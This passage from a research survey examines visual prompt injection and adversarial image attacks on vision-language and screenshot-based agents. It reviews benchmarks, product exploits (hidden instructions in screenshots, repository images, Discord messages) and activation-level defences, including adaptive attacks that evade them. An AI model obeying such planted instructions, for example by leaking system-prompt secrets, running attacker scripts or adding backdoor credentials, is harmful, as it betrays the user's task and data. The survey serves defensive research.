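The closest match to the kettle task is *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026. Qian and Kang (2026) asked agents to buy the cheapest item and altered the photo of a more expensive one. The attacker is a merchant who can change only their own product photo but also needs to know the layout of the page the agent will see. Qian and Kang concede that a seller wouldn't normally know this.

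The attack combines both kinds of target. One part pushes the model to click on the expensive item's position, and the other moves the photo's embedding toward those of cheap products. Across 200 scenarios, agents chose the expensive item 82 percent of the time with Qwen-VL and 79 percent with LLaVA-1.6, compared with 4 percent for unaltered photos. On Qwen-VL, neither part alone raised the rate above 45 percent.

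The agents' written reasoning suggests they were still trying to follow the user's instructions. In 45 percent of the successful attacks the researchers inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but described the item as a basic model or better value. In 30 percent it ignored the price, and in 25 percent it gave the product a neighbouring item's price. Such explanations can be rationalisations, but average attention to the price text also fell, from 0.28 to 0.11. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a typographic attack than to an injection, because the agent misjudges what is on the page instead of adopting the attacker's task.

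### Access, transfer and image compression

AgentHijack, Chameleon and MIRAGE all assume that the attacker has the agent's model. This is realistic for open models, which anyone can download. Against a closed model, the attacker has to optimise the image on other models and hope that it also works on the closed one.

Image attacks have long transferred poorly between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested over 40 VLMs and found that image jailbreaks barely transferred between them. Chameleon's results are consistent with this. OS-Atlas and UI-TARS are both further-trained versions of Qwen2-VL, and images transferred moderately well within this family (14 percent from Qwen2-VL to OS-Atlas on one site, and 19 percent in the other direction). No images transferred between LLaVA and any of these three models.

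Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Typed text is the same data for every language model, whereas an image reaches the language model as vectors in that model's own representation space. Suppose a model represents its input as $\phi$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi$. Another model could use the representation $Q^{-1}\phi$ and the weights $Q^{\top} w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Both give the same output for every input, because the rotations cancel. Now add the same vector $\delta$ to both representations. The outputs change by

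$$w \cdot \delta \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

An attacker who chose $\delta$ to do the most damage to one model has no reason to expect it to do much to the other. If the models differ by a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the other model is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original effect. This is 1.3 percent for vectors with 3,584 dimensions, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Real models aren't random rotations of each other, and Gupta and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transfer when the two models' image representations line up closely.

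That condition may also explain why perturbations that change a model's description of an image work on commercial models much more often than those that make it follow a chosen command. Encoders trained on similar pictures probably represent an elephant in similar ways, but how image vectors lead to an exact command depends on the particular language model. In Qian and Kang's study, optimising on an ensemble instead of one source model raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 13 to 41 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 39 and 35 percent. The tests consisted of a single click on a page with a known layout, and the models are now old. Even so, the results suggest that a merchant is more likely to succeed at misleading a closed agent about a product than at making it carry out a command.

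Image compression alone is a poor safeguard. Strong JPEG compression lowered the success rate of the price attack from 82 to 72 percent, and blurring lowered it to 68. Random noise was much more effective against Chameleon, reducing its success rate on a copy of the social media site RedNote from 60.8 to 11.8 percent for LLaVA and from 26.4 to 1.1 percent for OS-Atlas. Zhang and colleagues consider this defense impractical because the noise visibly degrades photos. But their own attack may change each pixel four times as much as the noise does, so the planted image is unlikely to look untouched.

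### The same output, but perhaps not the same features

CrossInject, AgentHijack, Chameleon and MIRAGE show that a model produces the instructed output, but none of these studies shows that a perturbation activates the same features as the written instruction. The output is weak evidence about features, because very different activations can produce the same output. For example, if a model scores a word as $w \cdot h$ with $w = (1, 1)$, the activations $h = (3, 0)$ and $h = (0, 3)$ both give a score of 3, although they are perpendicular.

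Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, come closest to looking inside. They perturbed 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." and tracked how highly the model's activations ranked the word "coconut" among the 152,064 entries in its vocabulary. In 38 cases the word appeared in the model's description, and in 153 the attack failed already at the encoder stage by the researchers' criterion. (The other nine met that criterion, but the word never appeared.) The table shows how far the perturbation moved "coconut" up the ranking:

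| Outcome | On entering the language model | At its last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The word appeared | 5,724 places up | 3,754 places up |
| The attack failed (sample of 50) | 3,619 places up | 1,580 places down |

The perturbation moved the image vectors towards the concept in both the successful and the failed cases, but in the failed cases the language model reversed the shift from about layer 15 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues describe the successful cases as amplification, although their shift became smaller. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 photographs, altered or not. The researchers attribute this to the model's architecture, but it could equally mean that this measurement didn't depend on the image. The results are correlational and concern an object, not an instruction. The researchers also didn't compare the activations with those for the word "coconut", either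 typed or shown in an image.

Features can also respond to the perturbation itself. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a robot model's activations during normal operation and found features that switched on and off with an adversarial patch. The patch was designed only to disrupt the robot's movements, so these features track whether an attack is present and can't represent an instruction.

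An experiment on an open agent could show whether perturbations and readable text carry commands by the same route. Researchers would give the agent the same command typed, written in an image and carried by a perturbation, keep only the cases in which all three produced the same action, and compare the features and task vectors. They would then switch off the attention heads that the model needs to read text in images. If the perturbation still worked when the written command no longer did, it would be using a separate route into the model. If removing the command's task vector stopped all three versions from working, their routes would meet at that point, even though they began differently.

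## Attacks on agents that act on screenshots

Most attacks on screenshot agents use words that anyone could read. They are harder to measure than attacks on a model that only answers questions, which succeed once the model writes the wrong text. An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent changes something, for example by sending a form or deleting a file. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare kettle prices, and a shop owner uses a banner on one page to tell the agent to sign up for a newsletter. The shop owner controls only that banner, and the user's request competes with it at every step. Signing up also takes several actions in a row, and the agent may get any of them wrong.

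Du and colleagues define success for a single step. If $x'_t$ is the screenshot with the planted content and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{mal}}$ is the set of actions the attacker is after, the attack works when

$$\pi(p, h_t, x'_t) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{mal}}$$

An attack's success rate per step can be very different from its success rate per task. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of clicking a planted button each time it appears. If the button appears in 15 independent steps, the chance of at least one click is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54 percent. If the attacker instead needs five correct actions in a row and the agent manages each one 90 percent of the time, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is $0.9^5$, or 59 percent.

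### Pop-ups that agents click

An early study, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), placed pop-ups on agents' screens and measured clicks per step. The agents worked on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy website tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark. They used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. Some agents received only screenshots, while others also received numbered labels on the clickable elements and a text description of the screen.

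Each pop-up showed a summary of the user's request and told the agent exactly where to click. On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86 percent of the steps in which it appeared. The test software ignored these clicks but counted each one, so a single agent could add 15 clicks to the total by clicking pop-ups for 15 steps. The number of tasks completed is easier to interpret. Given only screenshots, GPT-4 Turbo completed 9 of the 50 desktop tasks without pop-ups and 1 with them.

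A real attacker wouldn't normally know the user's request. When the pop-up showed a guess at the request based on the rest of the screen, GPT-4 Turbo's click rate with screenshots alone fell from 93.3 to 53.9 percent. A fake virus warning, which requires no guess, had a click rate of 90.0 percent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker hardly needs to know the pop-up's position, but this holds only for agents with numbered labels. When the pop-up didn't give its coordinates, the screenshot-only agent clicked it in 11.3 percent of steps, about as often as when the pop-up gave random coordinates (11.8 percent). The agent evidently had trouble finding the button. Newer agents are much better at locating buttons, so this problem has probably disappeared.

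### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* tests attacks meant to cause more than a click. Cao and colleagues wrote 306 test cases on working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email program. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest hotel in New York or replying to messages. The planted instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message or email on the other two. It might be to upload a private file, fill in a form with bank details, delete files or run commands. About 55 percent of the cases combine a leak of private data with an unauthorised action.

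Of the 306 cases, 219 are for computer-use agents, which can control the whole computer. The other 87 are for browser-use agents, which work only in the browser and receive the page's HTML as well as its image. The researchers ran two Claude models in Anthropic's computer-use framework and six models in Browser Use, an open-source framework. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

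To score each run, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the agent's log and voted on whether it had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. On 100 logs that the researchers labelled by hand, the majority vote was right about attempts in 98 percent of cases and about completion in 95 percent. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent attempted and completed the planted task, over three runs per case:

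| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8 / 31.7% | 59.4 / 36.7% | 19.4 / 16.7% | 59.0 / 46.2% | 38.5 / 37.2% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6 / 4.4% | 17.8 / 12.2% | 1.1 / 0.0% | 53.9 / 51.3% | 46.2 / 44.9% |
| Browser use, GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5% | 100 / 84.2% | 100 / 96.5% | 80.0 / 76.7% | 56.7 / 50.0% |
| Browser use, GPT-4o | 100 / 87.7% | 100 / 84.2% | 94.7 / 49.1% | 66.7 / 60.0% | 45.0 / 40.0% |
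| Browser use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100% | 100 / 98.3% | 100 / 96.5% | 23.3 / 16.7% | 41.7 / 36.7% |
| Browser use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5% | 100 / 84.2% | 94.7 / 84.2% | 86.7 / 73.3% | 56.7 / 46.7% |
| Browser use, Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 73.7% | 98.3 / 86.0% | 100 / 87.7% | 63.3 / 53.3% | 50.0 / 30.0% |
| Browser use, DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79.0% | 100 / 75.4% | 100 / 82.5% | 80.0 / 70.0% | 56.7 / 41.7% |

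The paper's abstract gives completion rates of up to 51 percent for computer-use agents and 100 percent for browser-use agents, the highest for any model on any single platform. The 51 percent is 20 of 39 runs by Sonnet 3.5 on Messenger, which has only 13 computer-use cases. Weighted by the number of cases, Sonnet 3.7 completed about 30 percent of all planted tasks as a computer-use agent and Sonnet 3.5 about 13 percent. The browser-use agents completed between 64 and 81 percent.

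Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for computer use to Anthropic's training against injection and an additional protective layer in its framework. Sonnet 3.7 was the only model in both groups. Its results support this explanation on Amazon but not on Messenger, where it completed 46.2 percent of planted tasks as a computer-use agent and 16.7 percent as a browser-use agent. The two groups also had different tasks, one involving files on the computer and the other files on Google Drive, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the protective layer.

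Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.7 percent of runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7 percent when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the planted task was related to the user's task. But replying to an email often means doing what it asks, so a user who requests replies has arguably given the senders some authority.

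A low completion rate doesn't mean an agent is safe. UI-TARS, a smaller model trained to operate screens, attempted 79 percent of the planted tasks on Amazon and completed none. It also carried out none of the commands in AgentHijack. A more capable agent with the same tendency to follow planted instructions would complete more. A system prompt warning about injected instructions had no consistent effect on any of the agents tested with it.

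### Requests that look like part of the site

The pop-ups in *VPI-Bench* state the harmful task openly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pop-ups that imitate ordinary site notices, asking the visitor to confirm they are human, sign in again or allow notifications. The button leads to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a permission page. Its destination is in the HTML but not in the screenshot.

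The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three attacker goals and ran each combination three times. Qwen3-VL-8B reached the attacker's goal in 92.0 percent of runs with screenshots alone. Giving it a list of the page's clickable elements as well lowered the rate only to 89.3 percent. Pages that the researchers had adapted to various defences and that had worked against Qwen also worked in 84 to 95 percent of runs with Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B.

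These rates come from small open models and a fairly lenient measure. On the fake sign-in page, typing any text counted as success, whether or not it was a password. But better reading can't solve the underlying problem, because a real shop may show the same sign-in request, and neither an agent nor a person can tell from the picture where the button leads.

### Repeat-After-Me

Newer models often ignore a plainly worded command in an image. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) rewrote their attack goals in the style of *VPI-Bench* and added them to pictures of documents. They asked three commercial models an ordinary question about each document and counted how often each model called a tool exactly as the attacker had specified. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, GPT-5.5 did in 9 percent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 18 percent.

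The researchers then replaced the task in the added line of text with an instruction to begin the reply with a particular string, such as the text of a tool call. The model can follow this instruction and still answer the user's question, so the two requests no longer compete directly. If the first attempt fails, another language model rewrites the line after seeing the response, for up to 1,600 attempts per image. The attack is therefore adaptive, and it doesn't require access to the target model's weights.

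They tested two goals with 100 cases each. One was the exact tool call, although the system prompt allowed the tool only if the user explicitly requested it. The other was to reveal a private fact from the system prompt, which told the model to keep such facts secret. The table gives success rates by case:

| Model | Private fact revealed | Exact tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
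| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% |

Most of the success against the stronger models came from rewriting the request over repeated attempts. Without rewriting, the new kind of request produced the tool call in 4 percent of cases on Opus 4.7 and 6 percent on GPT-5.5. A test with one fixed wording would therefore have made both models look almost immune.

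The attack may depend on a different process than an ordinary command does. Opening a reply with a given string is close to transcription, so the attention heads for reading may be mostly responsible. If they are, the model needn't represent the attacker's goal as a task, and removing a task vector might not stop the attack. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

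Several features of the test favour the attacker. The main results assume that the attacker knows the user's question and can query the model many times. When the researchers reused successful lines in other documents with other questions, the rate for tool calls fell to 30 percent on GPT-5.5 and 56 percent on Gemini. Lines developed on Opus 4.7 worked in 20 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 percent on Gemini. The documents were also part of the user's message, whereas a screenshot is normally a tool result. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker in tool results, because developers train models to give them less authority.

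### Simple defences against Repeat-After-Me

Chen and colleagues then took the images they had developed for the undefended models and tried them against seven simple defences. These are the success rates for tool calls:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt to call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
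| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and scaling back up | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, with injections filtered out | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The last method had the most even results. A smaller model extracts all the text from the image, and the agent's model receives this text along with the image. Warnings before and after the extracted text tell the agent's model not to trust it or follow instructions in it. The warnings may well matter more than the extraction, since adding one to the filtered text lowered Gemini's rate from 46 to 16 percent. Testing this would require using the same warnings in the same places without the extracted text.

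None of these figures measures what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because the researchers never revised the images to get past a defence. Blurring also makes small print harder for agents to read. In a separate study of questions about page images, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B followed planted commands less often when given the coarsest images, but its score on ordinary questions also fell from 48.7 to 42.2.

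### Demonstrations on products

In October 2025 the security team at the browser maker Brave showed that faint text in a screenshot could carry instructions to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes the team's conclusion that such injection is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". How well faint text works depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast of their added line until it nearly matched the page, the success rate fell from 47 percent to zero on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only from 85 to 77 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

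Attacks on coding agents followed in July 2026. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that the security company DeepKeep hid instructions in images in public code repositories. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable and disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. The article includes no success rates and no reply from either company. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks.

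Whether an attack works can depend on the software around the model, not only on the model's weights and the features they produce. Malwarebytes' *ghostcommit attack hides malicious ai instructions in images* (2026) describes an image that presented a malicious instruction as one of a project's coding conventions. In the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, Claude Sonnet read the image and wrote secrets into the source code. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the same convention and refused.

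Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, through a public Discord channel. One message with one image got the agent to overwrite a settings file that it loads at every start. After another message, it downloaded and ran the attacker's script. The attack completed a lasting change on the owner's server, an outcome that the tests with document questions did not measure.

### The same command as text and as pixels

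Most of these experiments can't show that the visual channel caused the results. In *VPI-Bench*, browser-use agents receive the planted command in both the screenshot and the HTML. To isolate the visual channel, researchers have to give the same agent the same command once as text and once as an image, and few have done so.

The pop-up study by Zhang, Yu and Yang partly separates the effect of the picture from that of the text. For agents that received both a labelled screenshot and a text description, they removed the pop-up's text from the description and left the picture unchanged. The click rate fell from 91.8 to 68.1 percent on desktop tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and from 62.1 to 42.9 percent on websites with GPT-4o. The picture alone was enough in most of the steps where the full attack worked, but the text made the attack more effective.

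In Chen and colleagues' simulation of OpenClaw, attacks using text alone succeeded in none of 100 cases on GPT-5.5 and in 32 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks using text and an image succeeded in 90 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An image can clearly strengthen an attack, but without a test of the image alone, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from combining it with text.

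*Render Before Reading* has the cleanest comparison. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle bank transfers, travel bookings and messages through tools. The researchers delivered every tool result either as text or as an image of that text. They began with seven fixed attack templates. For the banking tasks, they then pooled the attacks found by two automated methods and by human experts who had worked for 144 hours, and counted a success if any attack in the pool worked. The rates below are by combination of user task and attacker goal:

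| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Pooled attacks, text | Pooled attacks, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

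Text was at least as effective a channel for the attacker on every model. But against the pooled attacks, the difference nearly disappeared on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Liu and colleagues found something similar with questions about documents, where the model takes no action. All six models they tested were less likely to follow commands to add a line to an answer or reformat it when the commands appeared in images instead of typed text. But Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase in 78.0 percent of cases with image commands, compared with 98.7 percent with typed ones. In a test with longer, separate pages of instructions, the gap between typed and image commands to add a line fell from 37.4 to 3.3 percentage points for Qwen when the attacker could try eight wordings, while GPT-5-nano kept a clear gap.

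They also gave Qwen the words from a page image as typed text, including reading errors. Qwen obeyed 41.8 percent of the commands to add a line or reformat the answer, compared with 1.1 percent when the commands were in the image itself. A defence that extracts text without adding a warning can therefore make the model obey a command it would have ignored in the image.

DeepKeep reports that models refused an attack when it was given as text but followed it when it was given as an image. This would fit models that have memorised typed attacks, but the controlled comparisons suggest the opposite pattern.

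Even those comparisons used clean images of text rather than screenshots of websites, and the agents in AgentDojo call tools instead of clicking. Agents that act on screenshots may also lack the protection that images gave in those comparisons. *Render Before Reading* attributes the gap between text and image attacks to training in which nearly all instructions arrive as text. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions written in images, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, although the training data contained no attacks. They expect that training agents to operate screens will narrow the gap in the same way.

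## Detecting and removing injected instructions inside the model

A defender who runs an open model can read its activations while it processes a screenshot and change them before the model acts. If the instruction in the newsletter banner is represented along a few directions in activation space, removing those directions should stop the attack while still letting the model read the kettle's price. So far, the strongest results for this kind of defence are against perturbation attacks rather than readable commands.

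### How AVERT finds unusual directions

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that lets the model answer as usual and then checks whether the answer depends on something unusual in the image. It assumes an attacker who controls only the image but has the weights of the undefended model. The defender doesn't know whether an image has been altered, or what the attacker wants.

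A token's value vector is the information that an attention head copies from it. AVERT edits only the value vectors of image tokens, so it leaves those of the user's typed words unchanged, whereas Steinberg and Gal's edit changed every position in the sequence.

The researchers first compared altered images with their clean originals to measure how perturbations change these values. Part of the change was the same for every image token, so it reached the text whichever tokens the model attended to. Removing this shared part stopped 90 percent of successful VMA-style attacks, which optimise an image for one question, and 54 percent of successful ImgHijack-style attacks, whose images work across many questions. Removing a random direction instead stopped 8 percent.

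In real use there is no clean original to compare with. AVERT instead relies on statistics from 273 ordinary images. For each head it stores the average output $\bar\mu$ and a matrix $B$ that describes how strongly the outputs usually point in each direction. For a new image with average output $\mu(x)$, it computes

$$w = B^{-1}\big(\mu(x) - \bar\mu\big)$$

Suppose an image deviates by 2 along a direction where $B$ is 4, and by 1 along a direction where $B$ is 0.25. Dividing each deviation by $B$ gives 0.5 and 4, so the smaller deviation counts for more because ordinary images vary little along that direction. Removing $w$ alone stopped 93 percent of the VMA-style attacks and 43 percent of the ImgHijack-style ones.

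The surviving attacks seem to rely on changes that differ from token to token. To catch these, AVERT adds the directions $u$ with the highest ratio

$$\lambda(u) = \frac{u^\top C(x)\, u}{u^\top B\, u}$$

where $C(x)$ describes the new image's outputs in the same way that $B$ describes ordinary ones. Depending on the model, the final set contains 16 to 64 directions per head, out of 128. Dyslexify switches off the same few heads for every image, whereas AVERT works out a new set of directions each time.

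### Testing the answer before repairing it

Those directions also carry ordinary visual information, including printed text, so AVERT removes them only if the first answer fails one of two tests.

One test measures how much less likely the answer becomes once the directions are gone. If $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of the answer's token $t$ and $\ell_t^{\perp}$ is its log-probability after the removal, the score is

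$$s_{\text{LC}} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{t \in T} \big(\ell_t - \ell_t^{\perp}\big)$$

where $T$ contains the three tokens with the largest drops. If the probability of all three falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the score is 4.5, which exceeds the threshold of 3.59 for Qwen2-VL. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives 0.4, and the answer passes.

The other test replaces the user's question with three unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?", and measures how likely the start of the original answer still is. An answer to the user's question becomes very unlikely, but a reply that the image forces regardless of the question does not.

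If the answer passes both tests, the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise the model answers again with the directions removed in every layer. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 5 percent of answers to clean images would fail. On their development data, the tests flagged 99.5 percent of successful injections and 5.2 percent of answers to clean images.

They evaluated AVERT on four sets of attacks. ImgHijack forces a fixed string or leaks the user's question, and VMA has five goals, including denial of service. Self-interpreting images add spam or a web address to a helpful answer, and tool-call injection adds a command such as deleting all emails. The table gives success rates by attempt before and after the defence, and the share of its normal score that each model kept on average over thirteen ordinary benchmarks:

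| Model | ImgHijack | VMA | Self-interpreting | Tool calls | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 90.5 → 0.0% | 91.6 → 1.3% | 87.3 → 0.6% | 74.9 → 0.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.6 → 0.0% | 93.6 → 0.0% | 98.2 → 0.9% | 64.9 → 0.0% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 83.8 → 0.0% | 97.3 → 0.4% | 90.9 → 0.0% | 88.3 → 0.0% | 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 92.6 → 0.0% | 99.1 → 1.1% | 98.6 → 0.0% | 61.0 → 0.0% | 98.5% |

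The researchers had used attacks in the style of ImgHijack and VMA to choose the number of directions, but not the other two kinds, so the defence generalises at least to those two. It mostly harms longer answers, which fail the tests more often. Scores on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions, fell by 2.0 to 3.4 points. Average time per input on Qwen2-VL rose from 2.00 to 4.25 seconds.

Blocking the attacker's text also doesn't guarantee a good answer. A language model judged that between 59.5 and 70.4 percent of the answers on attacked images gave the user what they had asked for. An agent might ignore the attacker's command and still misreport what is on the page.

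This is good causal evidence that editing activations can stop perturbation attacks, but we can learn much less from it about features. AVERT picks directions that ordinary images rarely activate, regardless of what those directions represent, and removes between an eighth and half of each head's dimensions. An edit that large could disrupt the attack without isolating anything that represents the attacker's instruction.

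### Masking the most influential image tokens

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, remove whole image tokens instead of directions. They first slid a window of blanked tokens across a perturbed image on Qwen2-VL. Most positions made little difference, but blanking a few narrow stretches sharply reduced the attack's success, so the attack evidently depended on a small share of the tokens.

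Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), looks for those tokens with gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input changes some quantity inside the model. An obvious choice for that quantity is the probability of the first word of the reply. But if the attacker's reply starts with the same word as a normal one, such as "I", this probability reveals little about the attack. GTM therefore uses the length of $h_1$, the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the first word. The score of image token $e_j$ is

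$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2 \big\|_2$$

GTM sets the 5 percent of image tokens with the highest scores to zero before the model answers. This raises the average time per input only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

The paper proves that the score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the attacker's own objective would, provided that $h_1$ points roughly in the direction that drives the rest of the attacker's reply. This is a strong assumption. In an experiment where the attacker's reply began with the same word as the normal reply, the attack still succeeded 24.6 percent of the time with GTM, compared with 30.9 percent with the simpler score.

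GTM lowered VMA's success rate from between 90 and 100 percent to at most 1.6 percent on three models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on four models, the average success rate with GTM was 0.1 to 1.8 percent, about as low as with AVERT. But the models kept only 80.3 to 95.4 percent of their normal scores, because GTM blanks tokens in every image, attacked or not. In Zhang and colleagues' appendix, scores fell from 62.3 to 56.8 on MM-Vet and from 67.6 to 61.8 percent on a test of recognising tiny objects in large images, although they claim "virtually no performance degradation".

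A shopping agent needs to see tiny objects. On a full-HD screenshot of 2,691 tokens, GTM would blank 135, about as many as a standard banner covers. Ideally those would be the banner's tokens, but the score measures influence. When the user has asked for the cheapest kettle, the tokens that show the price should be influential too, so GTM might blank them.

### When the attacker knows the defence

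Both groups tried attackers who know how the defence works and optimise the image to get around it. For AVERT, one attacker required the target reply to survive the removal of the unusual directions, and another also tried to pass the two tests. For GTM, one attacker spread the image's influence over more tokens, and another applied the mask at every step of the optimisation. The AVERT tests used injections and the GTM tests used jailbreaks, all on Qwen2-VL:

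| Defence | What the attacker optimised for | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERT, image for many questions | Surviving the removal | 84.4% | 25.8% |
| AVERT, image for one question | Surviving the removal | 75.0% | 22.9% |
| AVERT, image for many questions | Surviving the removal and passing the tests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AVERT, image for one question | Surviving the removal and passing the tests | 16.7% | 14.6% |
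| GTM, smaller perturbation | Spreading influence | 82.7% | 4.6% |
| GTM, smaller perturbation | Surviving the mask | 82.7% | 19.1% |
| GTM, larger perturbation | Spreading influence | 68.2% | 26.4% |
| GTM, larger perturbation | Surviving the mask | 68.2% | 31.8% |

(For GTM, the column without defence gives the rate of an ordinary attack, not of the adapted images.)

An attacker who knows about AVERT can raise the success rate on Qwen2-VL from under 1 percent to about 25 percent. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker who also tries to pass the tests faces a trade-off, because hiding the signs of an injection weakens the injection itself. They may be right, but the adapted images mostly failed on the undefended model too, which could mean that the optimisation didn't work. The same doubt applies to a further attack on GTM, which made no progress in 10,000 steps, whereas the GTM attacks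 in the table used 1,000 steps each. A more patient attacker might do better, so these failed attacks set only a lower limit on what an attacker can do.

### Steering a model back to the user's request

The published experiments do not test AVERT or GTM on plain readable text. Nguyen and colleagues say their current setting is limited to perturbations, and Zhang and colleagues treat visible text as a separate class of attack. There is reason to doubt that AVERT would work on such text. Its 273 ordinary images include 40 photographs with text in them and 40 documents, so a banner in ordinary type may not look unusual.

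In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attached a white block with a readable command in black type to the side of a picture and asked Qwen2-VL-7B a question about the picture. Their defence uses activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text.

To find the direction, Lu and colleagues gave the model pictures with injected commands, followed by either the right answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two cases apart, and the probes were almost always right. They conclude that the model represents which instruction it is following. The probes' accuracy is weak evidence for this, since they may only have learned to tell the answers in the input apart. The steering results are more convincing, because shifting activations in layers 8 to 18 one way made the model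 follow the user more and the attacker less, and shifting them the other way did the opposite.

The full defence has three stages. A probe in the early layers decides whether the image contains an injection, steering in the middle layers pushes the model towards the user's request, and a probe in the late layers replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker. These are the results by sample:

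| Defence | Attacker's command carried out | User's question answered correctly, with injection | User's question answered correctly, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Prompt to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% |
| Training to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| Image editor that removes the command | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% |
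| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| ARGUS without the final refusal | 4.3% | 46.4% | 49.6% |

Steering stops most injected instructions, and the final refusal stops nearly all the rest. The image editor did slightly better, but it took about 13 seconds per picture, compared with 3 milliseconds for ARGUS.

Of the defences discussed here, ARGUS offers the best evidence that acting on a model's internal representation can stop it from obeying a written command. However, the direction it uses separates two kinds of behaviour and may not correspond to any feature of the command. The benchmark covers injections in images, video and audio but not typed ones, so it can't show whether typed and pictured commands share that direction.

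The test was easy because every attack used the same kind of command, to print random strings, and the clean pictures had no white block of text beside them, whereas screenshots are full of text. The attacker was also assumed to have no access to the model's weights. *CounterSteer*, a 2026 paper on a steering defence for text agents, notes that ARGUS and its closest relatives report no tests in an agent setting against attackers who know about the defence. More generally, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *STEERPROBE*, found that rewording harmful requests weakened three steering defences for vision-language models.

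### Why detectors need harmless text for comparison
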